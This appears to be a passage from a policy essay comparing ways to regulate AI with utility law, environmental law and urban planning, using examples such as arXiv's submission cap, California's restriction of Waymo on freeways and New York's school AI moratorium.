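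### How much market power AI companies have

A few companies sell most of the models that businesses use. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Those three shares alone give 2,770, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines.

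The cloud market looks less concentrated by this measure. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts Amazon's share of revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. The squares of those shares add up to 1,410, and the smaller companies would add little.

But customers change cloud provider much less often. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% did so in a year. Companies build their software around one provider's services, and moving it takes time and money. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave and phases out the fees for doing so.

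Model developers have a weaker hold on their customers than utilities do. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and lost almost half of that share in two years. By late 2025 the coding tool Windsurf let its users choose among more than 20 models. Switching still takes work. A hospital that changes its model, for example, has to test its software again. The programmers who left Windsurf evidently did not think the other models were as good as Claude.

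Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market can have a series of temporary monopolists, which they call "serial monopoly". A company that leads for only a few months might use the time to lock in customers or weaken rivals in the applications market. This could happen, and the Windsurf case shows that a developer may cut off a customer for strategic reasons. But Ramzanali and Rajan don't show that leaders have used a temporary advantage to raise prices.

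Prices have mostly fallen. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that the cost of matching the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test had dropped from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. That figure is for a fixed level of ability, though, and many customers want the newest model. Companies can also set low prices to drive out competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing billions of dollars a year when Ramzanali and Rajan wrote. Vipra and Korinek note that it is hard to prove a company is selling cheaply to gain a monopoly, and suggest that regulators start collecting data on developers' costs.

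Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one about six months behind. An insurer that wants software to sort claims could probably accept a model three months behind. If its supplier raised prices, it could download a free model and rent chips to run it.

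Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will do much for competition, because the companies that run them still need chips and cloud computing. They also describe how large companies can benefit from open software. Amazon built its own database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database, and Google used the open-source Android system to strengthen its position in mobile phones. This is a good argument for regulating the cloud but a less convincing one for regulating models, since customers can run the same open model on many clouds.

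On this evidence, there is a stronger case for treating the cloud as a utility than for treating models as one. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, and lists cloud computing among the services it covers. But *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026) reports that regulators had not designated any of the largest cloud companies for their cloud services. It attributes this to the design of the law, which assumes that a platform connects businesses with consumers, as an app store does. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses, whose customers may never know which cloud they are using.

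### What access rules leave out

If a government adopted all these measures, the insurer that refused the warehouse worker's claim would pay the same price for its model as other insurers and could easily change supplier. This would not help her if the model misjudged claims for broken wrists. Equal access might even lead more insurers to use the same model, so she would face the same mistake with them too.

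Cohen makes a broader version of this objection. She argues that utility law is mainly about access and largely lets companies choose the sources of their inputs and design their systems. A power company can meet its duty to serve with coal, nuclear or solar power, and a city can take its water from a river, from underground or from distant hills. These choices affect many people besides the customers, but utility law has few tools for dealing with those effects. In the United States, separate environmental laws limit what power plants discharge into air and water. Cohen adds that established companies have resisted cleaner supplies by using rules designed to secure cheap ones.

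Cohen's main concern about AI is data. Models sometimes present invented information as fact or produce callous or antisocial text. She traces both problems partly to training on material from online platforms, which are designed to track people and encourage certain kinds of content. Competition between developers won't remove these problems if they all train on that material. She wants companies to disclose much more about their datasets and how they assemble them. Datasheets for Datasets, a project based on the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components, offers a model for this.

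She also worries about making computing easier to get without asking what kind of AI this encourages. Cheaper access to huge data centres could help new developers compete, but it could also make the whole industry more dependent on those centres and the energy they use.

Narechania and Sitaraman have a partial answer to poor quality, which they think sometimes results from weak competition. A company might dominate the market for cancer-detection software because only it has the necessary data, and it would then have less reason to make its software more accurate. Wider access to data would help a competitor build something better. Narechania and Sitaraman don't claim that wider access would solve problems such as bias.

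Vipra and Korinek go further by including safety, privacy and audits among a utility regulator's concerns. Utility regulators have long supervised the quality of service, so this is not a large departure. But checking whether a model has judged a claim correctly is harder than checking whether the electricity is on. An official would have to decide which errors matter and how to find them, and rules on price and access don't help with that. Cohen accepts that the access proposals are good ideas but objects that they deal with only part of the problem.

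### Capture and innovation

Utility regulation can protect the companies it is meant to control. For decades, American regulators let the telephone monopoly AT&T forbid customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its network. The Federal Communications Commission ended the ban in 1968, after which customers could buy telephones, answering machines and later modems from other suppliers.

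AI companies may want a friendly regulator too. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout observes that they have asked for an agency that regulates only AI, and for federal law to override state laws. She sees both as ways to escape the rules that bind everyone else. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart also call for a new expert agency. They argue that Congress never dealt with the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and that quick fixes for AI alone will make matters worse. An agency that covered all these markets would depend less on one industry than the regulator Teachout criticises, although some of the same companies would lobby it.

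Sitaraman warns against treating every benefit to business as evidence of regulatory capture, since utility law was partly meant to help industry grow. The choice of regulatory tools matters more, because price control requires officials to negotiate with the company year after year over information only the company has, while separation leaves them much less to negotiate.

Free-market critics expect regulation to slow AI down. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the current proposals in a long series of demands for political control of new technology. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not. They think regulating the lower layers of the stack would help the thousands of companies that build on them innovate, as the telephone rules did.

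This answer works better for applications than for models. Cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, and a strict separation could end that funding. Model neutrality would let the investments continue. Some people might welcome slower progress, but utility law would be a roundabout way to achieve it. More competition could also push developers to release models with less testing. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that a few dominant companies might be more careful, because they would bear more of the consequences of an accident.

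The market may also become more concentrated before regulators have settled these questions. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that AI could follow the American railways, where a collapse in investment let the strongest companies take over weaker ones. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a March 2026 plan for what Congress might do after such a crash, which includes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall for AI". Congress passed the original Glass-Steagall Act in 1933, only after thousands of American banks had failed, to separate ordinary banking from investment banking.

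## Regulating AI by the methods of environmental law

An American power station has to satisfy environmental regulators as well as utility regulators. Environmental rules protect everyone nearby, including people who buy their electricity elsewhere, and a warehouse worker needs the same kind of protection from AI she has not bought. Environmental law has two methods that might provide it. One is to limit total pollution, and the other is to require impact assessments, which are studies that officials must publish before making some decisions.

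### Limits on the air and limits on the chimney

The US Clean Air Act limits both the pollution from individual sources, such as a factory or a type of car, and the concentration of pollutants in outdoor air. The second kind of limit, called an ambient standard, applies no matter who emitted the pollutant. The Environmental Protection Agency has set ambient standards for six pollutants or groups of pollutants, including ozone, lead and small particles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2022), these standards must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.

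Each state then writes a plan for meeting the standards. Officials list the sources of a pollutant, estimate what each one emits and use computer models to predict air quality. If the models predict a breach, the state must tighten the controls on existing sources. A company that wants to build a new factory needs a permit. Where the air already breaks the standard, the company must also offset the factory's emissions with cuts at existing sources. For the gases that form ozone, it must find 1.1 tons of cuts for every ton it adds in a mildly polluted area, and 1.2 tons in a seriously polluted one.

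Monitoring stations show whether a state's plan works. Dirtier areas get more time to comply but face stricter rules. If a state doesn't write an adequate plan or carry it out, the federal government punishes it in stages. After 18 months, new polluters must find two tons of cuts for every ton they add. Six months later, the state loses most new federal highway grants. The EPA can eventually impose its own plan.

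Environmental law needs to limit total pollution as well as pollution from each source. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, but a limit on each car does not control how many cars people buy or how far they drive. Areas with serious ozone problems must therefore also restrain traffic if people drive more than local air-quality plans assumed.

Ozone also resembles the shared mistakes of AI systems. It forms when sunlight acts on two other kinds of gas rather than coming directly from chimneys, so regulators limit those gases. When several employers' software rejects the same person, the harm likewise comes from the combination, and a regulator would have to act on each employer's software.

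### Dividing up a lake

The Clean Water Act makes the division of a total explicit. When a river or lake is too polluted to meet its standard, the state calculates the most it can take of each pollutant and shares that amount out. The EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula, which in words is:

total allowed load = shares of permitted sources + shares of diffuse sources + margin of safety

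Permitted sources, such as sewage works, discharge under a licence. Diffuse sources are everything else, including runoff from fields and natural sources. The margin of safety allows for errors in predicting how the water will respond. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* adds a reserve for future growth, so that some of the permitted pollution is left for new businesses.

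Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day and now receives 140, of which 60 comes from permitted sources (sewage works and factories) and 80 from diffuse sources (farms and natural sources). The state reserves 10 kilograms as a margin of safety and 5 for growth, then allots 50 to the permitted sources and 35 to the diffuse sources. The permitted sources must cut their discharge by a sixth, and the diffuse sources by more than half.

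The sewage works and factories will probably comply, because their permits have to be consistent with their shares of the pollution limit. States mostly rely on grants, advice and goodwill to change what farmers do, and may not know how much each farm contributes. J. J. Keller's *1302 definitions* reproduces the federal definitions, which allow estimates for diffuse sources to range from reasonably accurate figures to "gross allotments".

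The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of state officials in 2013. The officials reported that 83% of long-established plans of this kind had met their targets for permitted sources, but only 20% had met their targets for diffuse sources.

An AI regulator would face the same split. The few companies that train leading models correspond to the sewage works, and the many organisations that use those models correspond to the farms. If most wrongly refused insurance claims result from how insurers use a model, conditions on the model's maker will not prevent most of them.

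### Two papers a month

In October 2026, the scientific archive arXiv tried to control the combined load from many sources using only limits on each source. Researchers post papers on arXiv before journals review them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limits on 1 October, reported that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris attributed part of the growth to AI tools and called the limits a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation.

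arXiv now lets each submitter send up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). But it received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The total depends on how many people submit papers as well as how many each person sends. Suppose that in one month 30,000 people submit one paper each, 3,500 submit two and 500 submit six, which makes 40,000 papers. A cap of two per person affects only the last group, cutting their 3,000 papers to 1,000 and the total by 5%. If AI tools then help another 4,500 people finish a paper, the total rises to 42,500 without anyone breaking the rule. Under the cap, the original 34,000 submitters could still send up to 68,000 papers.

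Sources can also split up to get around the cap. It applies only to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting.

The October figure doesn't prove that the cap had no effect. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, and one month is a short test. But even if everyone obeys the cap, it cannot guarantee a particular total number of submissions.

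To cap the total, arXiv would have to start from the number of papers its moderators can check properly, say 36,000 a month. It would set some aside for errors and for first-time authors and divide the rest, and any division would cause arguments. Avasthi notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while the whole archive only doubled. Cutting every field by the same percentage would penalize mathematicians for a surge that came largely from other fields.

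The Clean Air Act offers a way to avoid that negotiation. The government caps the total emissions that cause acid rain and lets companies trade allowances within the cap. If arXiv did this, the allowances would probably go to the laboratories with the most money, which may not have the best papers.

Avasthi objects to any such limit, arguing that the cap makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, even when researchers use AI to do good work faster. A similar objection applies to pollution limits on factories, but a factory can often fit a filter and keep producing. The equivalent for arXiv would be better screening, which would reduce moderators' work on each paper without limiting the number of papers.

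### A limit on being rejected everywhere

Hiring is a better example of how an ambient standard for AI might work, because the harm is easier to count. In the earlier case, ten employers share one model and wrongly reject the same 5,000 of 100,000 qualified applicants. A source limit might require every employer's software to cut its error rate from 5% to 4%, but all ten would still wrongly reject the same 4,000 people.

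An ambient standard might instead require that no more than 1% of qualified applicants be wrongly rejected by every employer they apply to. At 5%, this job market would not meet that standard. The regulator's plan could move five of the employers to a second model that is no more accurate than the first. If the two models' errors were independent, the share of applicants wrongly rejected by all ten employers would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 250 people. The employers would still make 50,000 wrong rejections in total, but far fewer people would be rejected everywhere they applied.

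In practice, different companies' models often share mistakes. If the second model also rejected half of the people whom the first wrongly rejected, 2,500 applicants would still be rejected everywhere, and the market's rate of 2.5% would fail the standard. The plan would then need a stronger measure, such as having recruiters review some of the applicants the software rejected.

Someone would also have to decide which five employers switch. The Clean Air Act puts much of the burden on newcomers, through permits and offsets. A similar rule would let the first employers keep the model they like and make later ones use something else, or pay an existing user to change. That would be simple to run but would favour established firms. The regulator would also need records from all ten employers, and employers do not normally share these.

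### What the Clean Air Act has achieved

The EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011) projected that Congress's 1990 amendments to the act would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020. An archived EPA page about the study, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2011), put the benefits for that year at almost $2 trillion and the direct costs at $65 billion. These are forecasts by the agency that runs the programme. About 85% of the benefits came from fewer early deaths, so the result depends heavily on the value that officials place on a life.

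Economists have since measured some of the effects. A county whose air just breaks a standard faces stricter rules than a similar county whose air just meets it, and in 2003 Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone used this difference to study the early 1970s. They found that each 1% fall in particle pollution cut infant deaths by about 0.5%. In 2023 Janet Currie, John Voorheis and Reed Walker studied a more recent period and credited the act with more than 60% of the narrowing since 2000 in the gap between Black and white Americans' exposure to fine particles. Ambient standards have the most effect where the air is worst, whereas a limit on the average source can leave the worst places as they are.

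The rules that produced these gains reduced other people's employment and pay. Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties, although some of that work moved elsewhere. Walker found that workers in industries newly subject to the 1990 rules lost a total of about 20% of a year's pay, on average, and that the losses fell mainly on those who had to leave their firms.

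The act has also been slow. Its original deadline for meeting the standards was 1977, and Congress has extended it several times. By 2022 every area had met the carbon monoxide standard for more than a decade, but 49 areas still failed the latest ozone standard, and the worst of them have until 2038. The EPA is supposed to review its standards every five years and usually takes longer. Campaigners can sue to force an overdue review, but even between reviews done on time, an AI developer may replace its models many times.

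### Studying a decision before taking it

Unlike ambient standards, impact assessment does not require a measurable quantity, so governments can use it for harms that are harder to count. Most impact assessment laws are modeled on the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970.

The National Environmental Policy Act applies when a federal agency plans to build, fund or permit something. Agencies exempt most routine actions in advance. If they are unsure whether an action will do much harm, they write a short assessment. If significant effects are likely, they must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which compares the plan with alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them in a final version and announces its decision. Opponents with a stake in the outcome can ask a court to review the study.

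Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a court can send back an inadequate study, but it cannot stop a harmful project that the agency has studied properly. In 1989 the Supreme Court said that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* lists this as a common criticism of the process. Another is that the study happens once, before the project starts, with no monitoring required afterwards. Kaminski also sees public disclosure as a main purpose of the law. A council that had to publish a study before buying software to detect benefit fraud might have to explain why it was not hiring more caseworkers instead.

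Full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six, according to a review of 1,276 of them by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. A separate count found that final statements averaged 661 pages. Some of the delay came from funding gaps and changes of plan, which would have held up the projects anyway. Full statements are also rare. The GAO reported in 2014 that they made up less than 1% of reviews, while about 95% of actions fell under an exemption. It also found that the government had little information on the costs and benefits of the reviews, so nobody can weigh the delays against any improvement in decisions, as economists have weighed costs against benefits for air pollution.

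Lawsuits add time. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the average case ended 4.2 years after the agency's review. Agencies have responded by writing longer studies. In 2023 Congress tried to stop this by setting a two-year deadline and a 150-page limit for most full statements.

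The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court ruled that the board should have examined more closely the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Judges must now defer substantially to agencies on what to study, and a flawed study does not automatically invalidate an approval. The majority also held that an agency need not consider the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells.

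That ruling may speed up railway reviews, but it would be a poor model for AI, because shared mistakes come from the separate decisions of many organisations. If each organisation could leave the others' decisions out of its review, ten employers could each publish an accurate study without mentioning the applicants whom all ten reject.

### Rights without proof of harm

Smuha would have the EU borrow three mechanisms from its environmental law. The first is public oversight, including compulsory impact assessments. Before designing or buying an AI system, a public body would assess the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would publish the assessment and invite comments. If it went ahead, the system would have to meet set standards, and independent auditors could check it once it was in use. These later checks would avoid one fault of the American process,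 which usually ends when the project begins.

The second mechanism is public monitoring. The European Environment Agency gathers independent information on the state of the environment, and Smuha wants an existing or new agency to do the same for AI's effects on society. Its findings could help close the knowledge gap that keeps rejected applicants from suing.

Finally, Smuha would create procedural rights that people could use without proving that AI had harmed them personally. She takes these from the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on environmental rights. Under it, anyone can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason. People can also comment on environmental decisions and go to court if authorities ignore these rights or break environmental law, although national laws can restrict who may sue. The equivalent for AI would let a civil liberties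 group challenge a city's benefits software without first finding a claimant willing to sue.

These rights would mainly cover public bodies, so they would do little for the warehouse worker, whose employer and insurer are private companies. Smuha suggests exploring similar rights where private companies' AI significantly affects society, such as on social media platforms, while respecting business secrets.

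She found few of these mechanisms in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. It did not require companies to publish their risk assessments or let citizens complain to a regulator, and it treated each system in isolation. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority. It will also require public bodies and some companies, including lenders and life and health insurers, to assess certain high-risk systems for their effects on fundamental rights. They will send the results to the authority but need not invite public comment. This requirement is among the postponed high-risk rules, and it won't apply to a private employer's hiring software.

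### Impact assessments for algorithms so far

Canada has one of the oldest national schemes. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. They answer online questions about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the answers determine an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Departments publish the results.

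The process is much faster than an American environmental review, but departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments by spring 2024. At about the same time, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario compiled a register of 303 automated tools in use across the Canadian government. The gap shows that the public learned about most of the tools from researchers. It doesn't measure lawbreaking, because many of the tools don't make decisions about people or are older than the rules.

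New York City has a narrower law, which requires an independent auditor to test hiring software for bias every year and the employer to post a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do, so an employer with no report might be breaking the law or might have decided that it doesn't apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that city officials had already checked. The officials had found one possible violation, and the auditors found at least 17.

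Neither scheme forces an organisation to abandon a tool that performs badly, and the published figures don't show whether any organisation did so. They do show that when companies can decide whether a duty applies to them, they seldom decide that it does. Environmental agencies can also avoid full reviews, but it is hard to hide a railway from its neighbours, and they can sue.

Kaminski observes that a company may examine its own risks less honestly if it knows the public will read the results. She describes a compromise in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill before Congress. Companies would have sent summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would have published an annual report and a searchable collection of extracts. Journalists could have compared companies without seeing everything each had written.

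### Repairing a technology or refusing it

Kaminski's broader complaint is that most regulation of AI risk is designed only to fix the technology, on the assumption that people will use it. Of the European and American laws and proposals up to 2023 that she examined, only three raised the possibility of banning any uses, and none set up a true licensing system. They also made little use of conditional licences, compulsory off switches or set points at which an organisation must shut a system down. Most gave people no right to contest a decision and no compensation for harm, which is a matter for liability law.

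She also warns that such regulation favours harms that officials can count, and can make political choices look technical. When American regulators set limits for carcinogens in food, they used a factor of 100 to convert the results of animal tests into limits for people. The number looked scientific, but they had chosen it largely by intuition. The 1% in the hiring example is a similar choice. Experts can measure how many applicants are rejected by every employer, but they have no special authority to decide how many are too many.

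Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* argues that governments should make such choices early. The first fully synthetic plastic appeared in 1907, but scientists did not notice plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea until 1972. By then, manufacturers had built whole industries around the material. The EPA published a national strategy on plastic pollution in 2024, but following it is voluntary. The article predicts that AI will be as hard to remove as plastic once it is part of schools and workplaces. It recommends risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act and public education about AI.

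The history supports acting early more strongly than it supports those remedies. Plastic did its damage through quantity, but risk tiers assess systems one at a time. The article also reports that almost two-thirds of Americans don't recognise when they are using AI. Teaching them to recognise it would not reduce their ambient exposure.

Congress's 2015 ban on plastic microbeads in rinse-off soaps and toothpastes, which the article mentions only in passing, fits the comparison better. The beads built up in rivers and lakes, and manufacturers could easily replace them. In cases like that, Kaminski's missing question, whether a use is worth having at all, has a clear answer. Comparable AI uses would do little good, spread widely and have a cheap substitute. One might be refusing small insurance claims without human review, if a clerk could check them at modest cost.

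### No unit of pollution

A ton of sulfur dioxide is the same whichever chimney it comes from, so officials can add up, divide and trade tons. AI has no equivalent unit. Regulators could count tokens or computing power, but these measure how much people use AI, and translating a billion tokens of recipes may do less harm than one wrong diagnosis. For an interest as abstract as the rule of law, Smuha suggests measuring its parts separately, as existing international indexes do. Such indexes can reveal a decline over several years, but regulators could hardly use them to decide how much AI one court may use.

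This objection rules out a single limit on AI, but not separate limits on particular harms. Air law has no general unit of pollution either, and the EPA sets a separate standard for each of six common pollutants. A regulator could likewise set a standard for one harm in one setting, such as people being rejected by every employer, and leave the harms it cannot count to impact assessments.

The other difficulty is that the same AI output often helps one person and harms another, as when a ranking moves one applicant up and another down. The Clean Air Act limits soot from power stations without limiting the electricity they produce, but a limit on the amount of AI would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

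Phosphorus is a closer comparison to AI-written text than soot is. Farmers buy it because crops need it, and a lake without any would support very little life. The harm starts when the total exceeds what the lake can absorb, and the right total depends on what people use the water for. Similarly, a company might tolerate far more AI-written text in its internal memos than arXiv can in its archive. But submitted papers, unlike kilograms of phosphorus, differ greatly in quality, so a limit on their number will keep out some that arXiv's readers would have wanted.

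Regulators would do better to limit the harm itself, whether a person or a machine causes it. If a regulator cut the number of claims that insurers may sort with AI, claimants might wait longer for a clerk who made just as many mistakes. A limit on the share of valid claims that insurers refuse would cover both clerks and software, and an insurer whose software made fewer mistakes than its staff could keep using it.

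## Regulating AI by the methods of urban planning and building codes

Planning law and building codes guide city officials in deciding whether a restaurant may open on a particular street and whether a particular building can safely hold its customers. Officials rarely have to decide whether restaurants are good or bad in general. This approach could suit AI, because the same model can be harmless in one organisation and harmful in another.

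### From general plan to certificate

Many American cities start with a general plan, which describes how officials expect the city to grow over the next decade or two. The council then passes a zoning ordinance, which divides the city into districts and lists the uses each one allows. A residential district might allow houses everywhere, allow nurseries only with a board's approval, and forbid factories.

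Someone who wants to turn a shop into a restaurant, in a district that allows both, still has to satisfy the building code. The code contains the technical rules for construction, which governments usually adopt from model codes written by private bodies. The rules depend on the building's use. A restaurant fits more people into the same space than a shop does, so it may need another exit. The applicant submits drawings and receives a permit, and inspectors visit at set stages of the work. They check pipes and wiring before the builder closes the walls, because checking later would mean tearing the walls open. If the work passes the final inspection, the city issues a certificate of occupancy, which states the building's use and often how many people it may hold. An owner who later wants to run a nursery there needs a new certificate, even if little changes except the furniture.

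Owners can ask for exceptions. A variance excuses an owner from a rule that causes unusual hardship on one plot, such as a minimum distance from the road on an oddly shaped piece of land. A conditional use permit allows a use the ordinance provides for, but only under conditions such as closing by ten at night.

When the council changes the zones, existing businesses that no longer fit the rules can usually stay as "nonconforming uses". They normally cannot expand, and they lose this protection if they close for too long, often a year. Some cities also set a date by which these businesses must leave.

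### An inspector at the insurance company

Little has been written about applying planning law to AI. Writers who compare AI with cities mostly borrow ideas about who should hold power, and few discuss permits or inspectors. The parallel therefore has to rest on analogy and a few government decisions that resemble zoning.

For AI, a zone would be a kind of decision in a kind of setting, such as claims handling or a classroom. Ordinary zoning covers where companies may build data centres, not how AI behaves. A general plan for insurance might be to speed up payments with software while keeping people responsible for refusals. The zoning rules would then let insurers translate letters with AI freely, require a permit for software that recommends refusals, and forbid refusals that no person has reviewed. The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by purpose, but it does not require an inspection at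 the insurer before a system goes into use.

That inspection is the main thing building codes would add. A model that works well at one insurer may work badly at another that feeds it poor scans of handwritten forms, or gives its clerks 30 seconds to check each refusal. An inspector could run the installed system on a sample of the insurer's old claims, read the instructions the insurer wrote for the model, and watch a clerk try to overrule it. She should do this before the insurer lays off its experienced claims handlers, because mistakes cost much more to correct afterwards, as they do once a builder has closed the walls.

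The insurer would then get the equivalent of a certificate of occupancy. It might allow the software to sort claims under $5,000, up to 2,000 a week, and the insurer would need a new one before using the same software to look for fraud. Updates fit this scheme less well, because a model's maker can change it fundamentally overnight, which nobody can do to an occupied building. The certificate would therefore have to list what triggers a new inspection. One trigger could be a sudden change in the share of claims refused, which could reveal an update the maker never announced.

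The EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market works much like the protection for nonconforming uses. Cities protect old buildings partly because demolishing them wastes a large investment. Most software costs much less to change, so an AI rule could more easily set a deadline for old systems to comply.

### Driverless cars on city streets but not on freeways

California already regulates driverless cars in roughly this way. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits to companies such as Waymo. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to identify the conditions its cars are designed for, including the types of road, the area and the weather, and to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions.

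The company earns permission in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules adopted in April 2026. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before the company can apply to offer a commercial service. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

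A company must apply again for approval to add a type of road or a new area, change its hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and it must show at least 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that need approval does not include new versions of the driving software. The permit therefore controls where and when the cars drive more tightly than it controls their software.

The DMV can also narrow a permit without suspending it, by limiting the number of cars, the area, the hours or the types of road, or by requiring a person in the car. Local emergency officials can close an area for a few hours, and companies must order their cars out within two minutes.

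In November 2025, California's DMV expanded Waymo's permit well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard".

The DMV based its freeway restrictions on specific incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the DMV as saying that restrictions and corrective measures had followed similar incidents on 18 May.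 Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove to the DMV that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has given no date for a decision, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Under the DMV's rules, a company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force during this process, but the DMV must lift it once satisfied that the problem is fixed.

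Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it does little to reassure people repairing a closed lane. The restriction took the cars off the roads where they kept making one mistake, while rides on city streets continued. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 affected every service built on the model.

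Potter's account also shows that a permit officials can narrow and widen works only as well as their test of whether a repair has succeeded. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later in the year, and its cars drove into another closed zone in November.

### Classrooms in New York and Los Angeles

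On 2 September 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI by pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2026).

The policy sets different rules for different uses of AI in the same school building. Younger pupils may not use chatbots or AI tutors. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in five pilot schemes, but no pupil may use a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend. Taitt explains in *No AI until high school* that teachers may use approved AI tools to plan lessons and translate letters, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel a pupil in crisis. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* exempts assistive technology provided under a disabled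 pupil's individual education plan, much as a variance exempts a property from a zoning rule.

The city's stated reasons concern how children learn. Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", according to CBS News' *NYC officials ban AI in the classroom until high school*. The school system also warns that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased. These worries are reasonable, but they are not findings about a particular product like those the DMV had about Waymo.

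Political pressure mattered too. The city had banned the technology and then allowed it under the previous mayor. In March 2026 Samuels gave pupils' use of AI a "yellow light", meaning teachers should be cautious, which critics called vague. Thousands of parents then petitioned for a moratorium (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). More than half of the City Council signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits parents' organising with forcing the change.

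The moratorium covers only the 2026–27 school year, during which a coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts will study its effects and publish recommendations, according to the city's announcement (reproduced in Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*). The coalition should learn something about teenagers from the pilots, but it will learn much less about younger children, who won't be using AI.

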